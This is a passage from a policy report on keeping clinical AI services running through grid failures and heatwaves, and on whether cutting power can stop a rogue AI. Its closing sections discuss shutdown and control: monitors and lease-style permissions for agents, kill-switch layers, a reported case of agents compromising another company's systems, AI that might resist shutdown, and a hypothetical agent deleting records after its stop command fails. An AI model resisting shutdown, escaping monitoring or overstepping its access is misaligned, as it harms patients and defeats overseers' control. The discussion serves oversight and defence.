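A compressed copy of the main model also needs this testing. In its guidance, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, asks developers to test on hardware that exactly matches what the system will use, and to set separate requirements for each environment where that is impossible.

### A ladder of fallbacks

A service can have several fallbacks, each simpler than the one before and dependent on less equipment.

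| Step | What it can survive | What gets worse | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model in another zone | Loss of one building | Very little | Spare capacity and a loaded model |
| Same model in another region | A regional heatwave or grid collapse | Response time, and perhaps the latest data | Copied data and legal permission to hold it there |
| Small local model | Loss of the cloud or the link to it | Accuracy | Its own validation, battery and cooling |
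| Fixed rules, such as an alarm when a pulse passes a limit | Failure of the AI itself | Detection of subtle patterns | Limits agreed with clinicians |
| Trained staff | Loss of all the computers | Speed and the number of patients they can watch | Practice, paper forms and enough people |

Services need not take the steps in order. If a digger cuts the hospital's network cable, switching to another zone or region won't help, so the service should go straight to the local model.

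The lower fallback steps can fail for the same reasons as the upper ones. A heatwave that stops a cloud region may also overheat the hospital's server room, where the local model runs. Fixed rules are better placed on a bedside monitor that has its own battery and doesn't need a cooled room. The heatwave may also leave the hospital short of staff, as happened at Guy's and St Thomas'. Working on paper kept most patients safe there only because the hospitals treated fewer of them.

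Google's engineers warn that fallback code which never runs in normal operation often doesn't work when it is needed. Fixed rules take so little computing power that they can run all the time beside the AI model, so staff can compare the two and will notice if the rules stop running. Google also warns that complicated fallbacks can switch on by mistake, and advises having a quick way to turn them off.

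The screen should show which step is in use, because a nurse who believes the full model is monitoring a patient will leave that patient alone for longer than one who knows that only a pulse limit is active.

### Continue, degrade or stop

The right response depends on whether a poorer service would endanger people more than no service would. The answer differs among the three services below.

An imaging triage tool should be designed to degrade, because radiologists can wait some minutes for a copy in another zone or region and can work without the tool if none is available. The main danger is partial failure. If the tool has sorted 20 scans and another 15 are waiting unsorted at the bottom of the list, a radiologist may assume the whole list is ranked, and a patient with a bleed among those 15 may wait longest. When the tool fails, the list should return to order of arrival at once, with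 a notice that it is unranked. A poor ranking could be worse than none, so a small local model is worth having as a fallback only if it has passed its own tests.

A patient alarm should keep running, even if its quality drops. Its operator should keep a second copy loaded in another zone and run fixed rules at the bedside at all times. The system should switch to these backups automatically, since a patient whose heart has stopped can't wait for a manager to decide. For a few hours, a crude alarm that rings too often is safer than no alarm, though false alarms are a nuisance and become dangerous over weeks. If the bedside rules also fail, a separate device has to alert the nurses so they can start rounds.

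An automated agent that runs under monitoring should stop if its monitor fails. For example, an agent might install security fixes on a hospital's servers while a person or another program checks its actions and can step in. A power or cooling fault may take down the monitor and leave the agent running at another site. The agent should then stop, because the servers can usually wait a few hours for a fix, whereas an unchecked mistake could disable the patient records.

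One way to do this is to give the agent permission that expires unless the monitor renews it every minute. Once it expires, the servers reject the agent's commands. The check has to run on the servers because a faulty agent could bypass one in its own software. Stopping halfway through a change can also do damage, so each action needs a point at which the servers can complete or undo it.

As an exception to this rule, an agent that controls something that must keep running, such as a cooling plant, has to hand over to a simple fixed controller before it stops.

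### Drills under full load

A failover drill at a quiet hour can miss a capacity shortage. If three zones are each running at 40% of capacity, disconnecting one raises the other two to only 60%, and failover appears to work. At the busiest hour, with each zone at 80%, the same drill would push the remaining two to 120%.

Google's engineers put load testing first among their protections against overload, and advise increasing the load on servers until they fail, to see how they fail. They also suggest regularly running a few servers close to their limit. Netflix tests continuously under load while deliberately introducing faults. An operator of a safety-critical service can test at full load more safely by replaying old requests at night until traffic matches the busiest hour, then disconnecting a zone. The operator can end the replay if real requests begin to slow. The number of requests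 is a poor measure of load, because a long document or a large scan can take far more processing than a small one. Google recommends measuring the processing used instead.

A high success rate in drills is also weaker evidence than it appears. After 20 successful drills in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 successes in a row, or almost 25 years of monthly drills, and the system would have changed many times by then. Automatic tests of single parts can be run often enough to reach that number, but full drills are better at finding faults nobody had thought of.

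Some drills should remove two zones at once, because a heatwave can make zones fail together, and a drill that always leaves two healthy zones doesn't test for that. Ward staff also need to take part. By practising with the alarm switched off, they learn how long it takes to find the paper charts and how many patients each nurse can watch.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and their makers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. Makers may use technical redundancy, such as backups or fail-safe plans, to make the systems robust.

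The article therefore requires resilience, and redundancy is one permitted way of achieving it. It sets no availability figure, requires no second site and does not mention drills. A power cut at a data centre probably counts as a fault in the system's surroundings, although the wording emphasises interaction with people and other systems. A developer with one site and a well-tested fallback might comply, and that arrangement could be reasonable for a triage tool.

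The act's introductory notes, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, describe fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation. That suits the automated agent, but a patient alarm can be interrupted safely only if something else takes over.

AESIA's guidance goes further than the article. It recommends redundancy across geographic locations and tells deployers, the organisations that use a system, to know its backup and fail-safe plans. It also proposes that a system alert the people responsible when its robustness is compromised, and shut itself down if they do not answer within a safe time. If a patient alarm has no fallback, this shutdown would silence it, which is the failure the hospital needs to avoid.

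The obligations do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as employment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) puts AI in medical devices under the later date, so that date would probably apply to both the triage tool and the patient alarm.

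Systems already in use before those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore buy an alarm in early 2028 and run it for years without Article 15 applying to it. The act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it does not cover a missile-warning aid. The high-risk rules may not cover the agent that installs security fixes either, because the 2026 regulation limits "safety components" to systems intended to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, not merely to automate a task.

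## Field trials and rules on where and how data centres connect

A data centre that can cut its electricity use on request helps the grid get through a heatwave. Emerald AI, which sells software for this, tested it in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which ran on a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 processors doing AI computing in an Oracle cloud data centre. The local utilities' target was for the cluster to cut its power by 25%, hold the cut for three hours, make each change over 15 minutes, and stay below its earlier level afterwards.

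Emerald AI met the target on 1 and 3 May, each time during a utility's peak demand. In a re-enactment of California's grid emergency of August 2020, it cut power use by 15% and then by another 10%. In total, it ran 33 experiments of three to six hours, with 212 jobs.

Each job carried a label for how far its user would let average output fall over three to six hours. The strictest label allowed no drop, and the others allowed 10, 25 or 50%. To save power, the software lowered the processors' power limits, paused jobs or gave them fewer processors. Every job stayed within its allowance, though a training job with the loosest label could do so at half speed.

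The trial was small. An A100 draws up to about 400 watts, so all the processors together drew at most 102 kilowatts. The 25% reduction was therefore at most 26 kilowatts, roughly what 20 American homes use on average. The researchers measured power at the processors, not at the building's meter, so the 25% excludes cooling and the rest of the servers. They also chose the jobs and profiled each one beforehand, which a cloud company could not do for every customer. Most of the researchers worked for Emerald AI, and the others for Nvidia, one of the utilities and the research institute EPRI.

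In October 2025 Emerald AI and its partners announced a far larger test site, a 96-megawatt data centre in Manassas, Virginia, due to open in 2026. Only measurements at the site's grid connection could show whether the method works at that size.

### Why live services cannot slow down

The Phoenix software left real-time inference alone. If a share s of the computing cannot slow down and the site has to cut its power by a share c, the rest has to cut by

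c / (1 − s).

The first three rows of the table use mixes of jobs from the trial, on the assumption that all processors draw the same power. The last two are hypothetical.

| Share of processors whose work cannot slow down | Cut needed from the rest to save 25% overall |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 19% | 31% |
| 44% | 44% |
| 75% | 100% |
| 90% | Impossible |

A site that mostly answers urgent requests therefore has little to offer the grid. Even the 10% label would be unsafe for a patient alarm, because it limits only the average. Over three hours, an alarm could stop completely for 18 minutes and still be within the limit. The label might be acceptable for imaging triage if radiologists knew about the delay, but not for a missile-warning aid.

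Flexible computing may still help these services if other workloads at the same site reduce their power instead. If 10 megawatts of a 100-megawatt site run clinical services, the other 90 can provide the whole 25-megawatt cut by using 28% less power. The same labels would be useful when the site is on generators. Enough fuel for 12 hours at full load lasts about 16 hours at three-quarters load, and much longer if only the clinical servers and their cooling stay on.

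This depends on correct labels. A hospital's supplier might accept a discount for flexible computing without telling the hospital, and the software would then slow the alarm because its work was labelled flexible. Colangelo and colleagues want to move urgent work to data centres elsewhere during a shortage instead of slowing it. That requires the same spare capacity and loaded models as failover, and a heatwave may leave those data centres short of power too.

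They cite research suggesting that a 25% cut for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 gigawatts of new American data centres. They call this "far less than 1% of the time", but 200 hours is 2.3% of a year. The computing lost would be about 0.6% of the year's total. For an operator of live services, the number of hours matters more than the lost computing, because a mistake in the labels could do harm during any of those hours.

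### Choosing a site, and then a second one

A data centre's location determines much of its exposure to climate and grid stress. The three sites below are hypothetical, and their scores, from 1 (poor) to 5 (good), are rough judgements.

| Criterion | Hot, dry area with cheap land | Cool area with a weak grid | Established cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Water | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Grid strength | 4 | 1 | 4 |
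| Latency (network delay to users) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Freedom from shared hazards | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 16 | 17 |

Climate exposure figures such as First Street's apply mainly to the first two rows. Good engineering, such as dry coolers sized for 50°C at the desert site, can also change the entries in those rows.

Grid strength depends partly on how large the site is relative to the surrounding grid. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026), in *From Barrier to Bridge*, calculate that a 10-gigawatt campus would equal 6% of peak demand on PJM's grid but 39% on New England's. Grids rely on customers' demands rising and falling at different times. In AI training, however, thousands of processors start and pause together, which can change a campus's demand by hundreds of megawatts in seconds. Demand from inference follows user activity and varies smoothly. A small, steady inference site next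 to a training campus may suffer voltage disturbances caused by the campus, so a hospital's AI provider should ask who else uses the substation.

The cluster scores badly on shared hazards because its sites depend on the same lines and can all switch to backup power at once, as data centres in Northern Virginia did in July 2026.

The cluster scores highest in the table only because of latency. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, which is a negligible delay for a patient alarm. Without the latency row, the cool site leads with 14 points, followed by the cluster with 12 and the desert with 10. An operator might still prefer the cluster for its many separate network routes, which the table does not score.

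The scores don't help in choosing a second site. Every building in the cluster scores about 17, so an operator who chose the two best-scoring sites would probably pick both from that cluster.

Suppose each cluster site is down 0.1% of the time and a fifth of those failures hit both. The pair is then down together for about 1 hour and 45 minutes a year. Now replace one of them with the cool site, and suppose its weak grid makes it three times as bad, down 0.3% of the time. If only 1% of the cluster site's failures also hit the cool one, the joint downtime is

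0.00001 + (0.00099 × 0.00299) ≈ 0.000013 of the year,

or about 7 minutes. The worse building makes the better partner, provided that it is on a different grid and in different weather. If the operator's first site were in the cool area, another building there would be the wrong second choice for the same reason.

### What NERC asked utilities to do

Once a developer has picked a site, the utility decides how the site may connect to the grid. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). In an earlier survey, NERC had found that utilities and grid operators generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres and other large computing sites. The alert lists seven "essential actions".

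| Action | What utilities and grid operators should do | Possible benefit to services inside |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Modelling data | Collect each site's power use, UPS settings, backup generation and type of computing | Planners can predict which sites will leave the grid together |
| 2. Studies | Find places where a sudden loss of computing load would endanger the grid | Fewer wide blackouts |
| 3. Changes | Review a site again when it grows, alters its settings or changes its purpose | A mine converted to AI gets a fresh check |
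| 4. Commissioning | Test the finished site, at full load where possible | Faults appear before customers arrive |
| 5. Faults | Prevent the grid from cutting off sites during faults that clear normally, and help customers improve ride-through | Fewer switches to backup |
| 6. Recorders | Install devices that record each site's response to a disturbance | Better investigations |
| 7. Communication | Set up direct contact with sites and send instructions in emergencies | Time to start generators calmly |

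The tests in the fourth action should include raising and lowering the voltage by 10% with the computers installed and running. That would expose some bad settings. But the voltage dips in Northern Virginia in July 2024 were far deeper, so a site could pass the tests and still disconnect from the grid during a real fault.

The fifth action has a large gap because its main provision excludes "customer-initiated load reductions", NERC's term for a data centre switching itself to its own supply. The load in Virginia left the grid this way. For those cases, NERC only asks utilities to work with customers, "where possible", on improvements within the limits of their equipment.

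The alert required its recipients only to acknowledge it by 11 May and report by 3 August, largely on how much work its seven actions would take and whether they planned to do it. It states that they face no penalty for not taking the actions. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), published in July, said that utilities "must implement" the actions, but the alert's own wording shows that they are not mandatory. The law firm Morgan Lewis reads it the same way in *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). The firm adds that the alert, though at NERC's highest level of severity, does not directly affect data centres. NERC can give orders only to organisations on its register, and in May data centres were not on it.

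### Registration and the federal decisions

NERC plans to register the largest sites and then write standards for them. Its draft criteria in May covered sites of 20 megawatts or more, connected at 60 kilovolts, with over a megawatt of computing equipment. By August the threshold had risen to 50 megawatts at 100 kilovolts, according to Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, a presentation for the Texas grid operator. Howland (2026), in *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*, reports that MISO, which runs much of the grid in the central United States, has proposed a similar threshold. MISO would class a site as a computational load if it exceeds 50 megawatts and at least 25 of those supply computing equipment.

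Meier describes three draft standards. The first requires owners to supply data for studies before they connect and to update it at least every 13 months. The second requires owners to follow grid operators' instructions and keep a working line of communication. The third requires recorders, including a log of when circuit breakers open and close, among them the breakers on the site's own generators. Those logs would fill part of a gap in the Virginia records. Investigators could see whether a site's generators took over after it left the grid, but not whether the chillers restarted or the servers stayed up.

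None of the three requires ride-through. NERC left that for a second phase in 2027, and its working group has proposed a scope that includes cooling equipment and separate dates for sites already in operation. PJM did not want to wait, and David Souder, a PJM director, argued that the requirements have to exist "before the load comes on the system", as Utility Dive reported after the July transfer. His argument is reasonable, since changing UPS settings across dozens of finished buildings is slower than specifying them in advance. But hasty rules could do harm if they made a data centre stay connected through a dip that its cooling equipment could not withstand.

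The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which must approve NERC's standards before they become binding in the United States, has so far issued procedural orders. On 18 June 2026 it told the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify or reform their rules for connecting large customers. The orders did not change existing terms or prescribe new ones, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026). The Trump administration had suggested a single national rule, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026) explains that FERC thought ordinary rulemaking would be too inefficient, and that it may still act more directly if it finds the replies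 unsatisfactory.

On 16 July, six days before the largest Virginia transfer, FERC made NERC's voluntary timetable mandatory. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) requires NERC to file the first standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for the next ones by 1 March 2027. The drafts passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC filed its proposals in November, ahead of the deadline (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*), but they are not binding until FERC approves them.

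The grid operators' replies to the June orders also came in November. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM proposed to study new power stations and new large customers together in a single one-year review, while other operators concentrated on flexible demand, customers who bring their own generation, and clearer costs. Most of these proposals concern who may connect, how fast, and who pays. Those on flexible demand could make arrangements like the one tested in Phoenix routine, which would also spread the problem of who labels the jobs.

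### Ireland's condition and Virginia's proposed pause

Ireland requires more of developers. Its grid company had in effect stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin, and in December 2025 the energy regulator set the terms for new connections. A new data centre must provide generators or storage, on site or nearby, that can match the power it requests from the grid, and this equipment must take part in the wholesale electricity market.

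The Irish rule protects the grid from a shortage of power stations, which the American drafts do not try to do. It might also keep the computing running, because a site with enough generation for its whole load could operate through a long blackout. Its generators would have to be able to start and run without the grid, which not every power plant can do. The two uses can also conflict, because if a generator breaks down while supplying the market during a heatwave, the site loses part of its backup on the day it is most likely to need it. An AI provider serving a hospital would therefore want separate emergency generators as well.

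A proposed moratorium on new data centres in Virginia would pause the growth of the world's largest cluster, but the buildings that disconnected from the grid together in July 2026 would keep running with the same settings. The effect on reliability would depend on where developers built instead. New sites in Georgia or Texas would be on different grids and could serve as second sites for services in Virginia. New sites in Maryland or Pennsylvania would still be on PJM's grid and would often face the same heatwaves as Virginia. The moratorium could also keep older halls, whose cooling was designed for a milder climate, in use for longer.

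### Does any rule ask what the computing is for?

The American drafts do cover what a site is used for, because planners need this to predict how its demand will change. NERC's alert tells planners to find out whether a site does ordinary computing and storage, AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining, and the first draft standard asks for the "expected use(s) or behavior(s)" of the equipment. The "inference" category doesn't separate a patient alarm from a program that writes advertisements, because the two draw power in similar ways.

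The drafts, as Meier summarises them, do not treat clinical services differently from other loads. A grid operator could give the same instruction to a mine and to a data centre that runs a hospital's alarms, and the data centre's owner would have to decide which servers to stop. The drafts also leave out hospital server rooms, including the two that failed at Guy's and St Thomas', because none comes near the 50-megawatt threshold. That is reasonable for a grid rule, since a server room cannot destabilise a region's grid.

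The Irish and Virginian measures also treat data centres as customers of the grid. Two EU laws come closer to linking a data centre's power supply to the services that depend on it. The AI Act classifies systems by use but has no specific provisions on their electricity supply. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers both health-care providers and the companies that run clouds and data centres, and requires them to plan for continuity and report serious incidents. A hospital under NIS2 has to consider the security of its suppliers, which could lead it to ask where its AI tools run, but the directive does not require anyone to tell a grid operator the answer. No rule described here brings together the grid operator's knowledge of how much power a building draws and the hospital's knowledge of which tools its patients depend on.

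### Should some AI services count as critical infrastructure?

Governments give systems such as water and electricity a special status because society cannot do without them for long. Britain gave data centres this status in September 2024, which brought them government help in preparing for and recovering from serious incidents. It designated data centres as a class, without singling out those that run medical AI.

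The best argument for extending such status to AI services is that hospitals in many countries already have it, while the computers they rely on may not. When a grid operator plans rotating power cuts, it can spare the circuit that feeds a hospital. But if the hospital's patient alarm runs in a data centre 200 kilometres away, that data centre may lose power and wait behind others for diesel. Giving it the same status could make it less likely to be cut off and help it get diesel sooner. The status could also carry duties, such as testing failover and reporting to the health authorities after each outage. Those reports would start to provide the missing evidence on patient harm.

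There are serious objections to giving a whole building priority status. It would protect a great deal of computing that does not warrant it. If clinical services use 2 megawatts of a 100-megawatt site, and the grid operator spares that site when it has to shed 100 megawatts, it must instead cut off the equivalent of about 80,000 American homes, some of them with patients on home oxygen machines. AI companies would have a strong incentive to claim the status, and priority would help little once most large customers had it. Hospitals might also put less effort into their own fallbacks. A public list of critical sites would be useful to attackers, and the drone strikes in the Gulf make that concern hard to dismiss.

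Attaching the status to the service would avoid the worst of this. The hospital and its supplier would tell the authorities, in confidence, where the service runs, how much power it needs and how long patients can safely be without it. In the example, the protected amount would be about 3 megawatts including cooling, and the operator would switch off the rest when ordered. The Phoenix trial suggests that software can separate the two kinds of work, at least in a small cluster. A triage tool would probably not qualify if radiologists could do its work for hours. A patient alarm would qualify if the ward had no adequate substitute, though regulators could fairly ask why it had none.

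Priority access to grid power or diesel would have made no difference in most of the outages in operators' reports, because the equipment that failed was inside the buildings. The duties that come with critical status, above all maintaining a second site and running regular drills at full load, would help patients more than the privileges.

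## Whether control of electricity supply can help people oversee AI

AI systems cannot run without electricity, so people often propose cutting the supply as a last resort to stop one that is doing harm. American officials and grid operators already have emergency powers over the electricity that data centres use. But legislators wrote those powers to protect the grid, and a data centre disconnected from the grid usually keeps running on its own generators.

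### What the existing powers allow

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US Energy Secretary declare an emergency when demand jumps or electricity runs short, and then order whatever generation or delivery would best meet it. The Department of Energy used this power at least six times between January and September 2026 to let the grid operator PJM call on large customers' backup generators, for a few days at a time. The order of 26 January, summarised on the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) page, named data centres.

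The Department of Energy's 3 July order, *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), allowed PJM to direct backup generators and batteries to run as a last resort, just before or during the third emergency level, when customers face involuntary power cuts. PJM then had a day to send the department a list of those it had used. It had come close to using an earlier version of the order on the evening of 2 July.

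The order requires customers to generate electricity but lets them keep using it. A data centre that complies draws less from the grid while its servers run as before. However, its services are at greater risk of interruption, because if the generators fail, the site's only backup is a grid that is close to cutting customers off.

The department exempted backup generators that serve critical needs, including those at hospitals, defence sites, emergency call centres and "other similar facilities". It did not say whether the exemption covers a data centre running a hospital's patient alarm.

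In September, the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps the Mid-Atlantic Powered During Hot Weather Conditions* (2026) put unused backup generation nationwide at more than 35 gigawatts. Grid planners see these generators as a reserve, but they also make it harder to stop a data centre by disconnecting it from the grid, since backup power can keep it running. Many of the generators, however, belong to factories and other businesses.

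The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which became law on 20 June 2025 according to the law firm Bracewell (2025), covers new or expanded sites above 75 megawatts, a threshold that the state's utility commission can lower. Their owners must tell the utility about any backup generation that can supply at least half the site's demand. In an emergency, once the grid operator ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy, it can have the utility order these customers to run their generators or cut their demand.

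A separate part of the law comes closest to an off switch. Before connecting a new customer to the high-voltage network, a utility must have a procedure, and any equipment it needs, for cutting that customer's load during "firm load shed", when operators disconnect customers to save the grid. The requirement applies only to sites connected after 2025, and it exempts critical gas facilities and industrial customers whose own premises would become dangerous without power. The industrial exemption does not cover a data centre that serves a hospital elsewhere, because the patients at risk are not on the data centre's premises.

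The Texas equipment could cut grid power to a data centre running a harmful AI system, but the law provides for its use only when the grid is short of power. The data centre could also switch to its generators, as it would in any other power cut. A third provision pays large customers to reduce demand and gives them at least 24 hours' notice, which is far too slow for an emergency involving software.

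### The argument in five premises

Supporters of electricity as an oversight lever need five things to be true:

1. Officials can identify the sites that run the system.
2. Cutting the supply stops the computing.
3. The service does not simply continue somewhere else.
4. The cut can be narrow enough to spare other people's services.
5. Someone has the authority and the will to order it.

The plan fails if any of these five is false. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true in a given emergency, all five would be true about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

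### Finding the site and stopping its computers

Utilities know where the largest data centres are, because a campus drawing hundreds of megawatts needs its own substation. But running a model takes far less computing than training it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), points out that the sites that could run a system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could train it. A service that fits in one 200-kilowatt rack accounts for 0.4% of the demand of a 50-megawatt site, which is too little for the utility to identify from its meter readings.

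Supporters reply that owners could be required to declare what their sites run. There is a precedent in Canada, where Hydro-Québec puts cryptocurrency mines on a special tariff and can cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice. Research on compute governance, which studies how governments could oversee AI through its processors and data centres, has also considered electricity as a source of information. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests power monitoring as a possible way to check that a large cluster is not doing dangerous AI development, but leaves it as a question for research.

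Declarations could work for a training campus because its use changes slowly. In a shared cloud, a customer's software may run in a different building from one week to the next, so officials would have to ask the cloud company where it was running.

On-site generation is the biggest difficulty in using electricity supply to oversee AI. Colgan and colleagues note that backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that cut their grid connection. Even a site with 12 hours of fuel could keep computing for that long after losing its grid supply.

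Officials could also order the generators off, as firefighters did at an AWS site in the Emirates in March 2026. The computers would then stop once the batteries ran down. But someone inside the building would have to turn off the generators, and that person could just as well switch off the servers, so disconnecting the site from the grid adds little.

Cutting the electricity supply works best at sites with little backup power, such as some large training halls, and worst at the well-protected sites that hospitals and other customers choose for services that must not stop.

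### Copies elsewhere and neighbours in the same building

If a service has copies running in three zones and one zone is disconnected, the other two take over. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down an AI system as fairly simple technically while it is confined to data centres, and much harder once it runs widely on other computers. Even when a system is confined to data centres, officials have to reach every one that holds a copy, and some may be abroad.

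In September 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, as well as data centres if they threatened national security (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The British government rejected such powers, partly because blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

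That is a good objection to a national ban on a model that anyone can use from abroad, but a weaker one to stopping a single agent that is damaging a hospital's systems from a building in Britain. Even a few hours' pause could help in that case. A big training run is also hard to move, since few places have tens of thousands of free processors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes restricting access to computing worldwide so that dangerous training runs cannot begin.

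It is hard to cut power only to an AI system when it shares a building or power line with other users. A large campus with its own substation can lose power without affecting the neighbourhood, but a smaller data centre may share a line with homes or a clinic. Dozens of companies may also rent space in the same data centre, and switching off its supply cuts grid power to all of them, including any that serve patients.

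Some supporters accept this bluntness because they have an extreme emergency in mind. If an AI system threatened thousands of lives, losing a building full of other services would be acceptable. But Colgan and colleagues argue that the case for cutting power rests on a moderately dangerous system in a known place that its developer cannot shut down, rather than on a catastrophe in which officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. With a moderately dangerous system, the harm to the other tenants' customers from cutting power could easily exceed the harm from the AI system.

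### Authority and will

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut a data centre's power fast enough to stop an AI system that had escaped control. If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, the realistic option would be a court order. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting a site because of what its computers are doing to people far away.

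The wording of the emergency powers supports this conclusion. Section 202(c) requires a shortage of electricity or of the equipment to supply it, and a misbehaving AI system is not a shortage of either. Many local building codes let officials disconnect a building's power to remove an immediate danger to life or property. But these rules were written for hazards like fires and faulty wiring, and a data centre's lawyers would surely argue that the danger has to come from the building itself.

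Legislators could create a new legal power, but it would not deal with the generators or the copies at other sites. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out that decision.

The person with the authority to order a shutdown also has to use it. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* cites as a warning the OpenAI board's dismissal of chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman was back within days, after employees and investors objected. The parallel is loose because the board was not trying to shut down an AI system, but a shutdown that cost customers millions would meet similar pressure. The evidence of danger might also be ambiguous until late. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a forum essay, describes faster ways to shut down data centres as perhaps "a minor palliative"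 and puts more weight on noticing early how capable a system has become.

### Four places to stop a system

Cutting the grid connection is only one way to stop an AI service. The data centre's operator can switch off equipment in the building, a cloud company can suspend a customer's account, and the service's own operator can stop an individual workload, such as one agent or one model. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the outages and start-up times in earlier sections, and they exclude the time needed to get an order.

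| Stopping point | Speed | Precision | Reversibility | Collateral harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Seconds to open the switch, but 12 hours or more to stop the servers if the generators work | Poor: the whole site | Poor: hours of restarting, and possible damage to data | High |
| Building | Minutes with staff on site, hours without | Fair: a row, a hall or the whole site | Fair: usually hours | Medium to high |
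| Cloud account | Minutes | Good: one customer, in every zone | Good: minutes to hours, if the provider keeps the data | Low to medium: the customer's other services |
| Individual workload | Seconds | Very good: one agent or model | Very good: minutes, including reloading the model | Low |

The grid connection ranks last on every measure. Colgan and colleagues also put it last in their list of six responses, as the costliest and least precise.

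Unlike cutting power to a building or through the grid, suspending a customer's cloud account applies wherever the cloud company runs the customer's software, so failover to another zone does not defeat it. Governments can already act at this level without cutting off electricity. In the summer of 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new models from Anthropic, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

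The bill in that headline, the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also doesn't cover electricity. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it in July with a Republican co-sponsor. It would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop a model answering requests, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these after a serious incident. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider gentler steps first, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup, a step that could matter a great deal to a hospital.

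The bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. It would not cover a small model built to watch patients, but an order against a large company's general model could disable a hospital alarm that relied on it.

Software stops can also fail. A powerful AI system runs on many computers, so unplugging one machine won't stop it, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Companies are therefore building layers of controls that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources the agents use. OpenAI rebuilt its response system after its agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and wants shutdown in severe cases to be fully automatic. A capable AI system might also resist being shut down, so operators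 should not depend on one layer.

Suppose the command to stop an agent fails one time in 50, and an attempt to cut power to its servers fails one time in 20. If those failures are independent, both fail only one time in 1,000. But if both commands go through the same management software, an outage of that software makes both fail. An electrical breaker that staff can open by hand is a better backup because it shares little with the stop command. This is the best argument for keeping a physical stop, though it supports a breaker inside the building more than a switch on the grid.

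### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

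The article therefore lets the people who use the system, such as hospital staff, stop an individual workload. It does not mention electricity or give officials the power to disconnect anything. Like Article 15, it does not apply yet.

For some services, a sudden loss of power would violate the requirement for a safe state. If the servers behind a patient alarm lose power, the alarm stops and the ward isn't safe until a fallback takes over.

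### A misbehaving agent beside a hospital alarm

Suppose one supplier runs two AI services in the same server hall under the same cloud account. One is a patient alarm for several hospitals. The other is an agent that maintains databases for other customers, some of them clinics. The agent starts deleting records, and the supplier's command to stop it fails.

The remaining choices depend on what the supplier arranged beforehand. In the right-hand column, each service has its own account and power circuits, and a second copy of the alarm is already running in another zone.

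| Action | Services together | Services separated |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the grid | Both run on generators for hours, then both stop | Both run on generators for hours, then the agent stops and the alarm continues in the other zone |
| Cut power to the agent's servers | Both stop | Only the agent stops |
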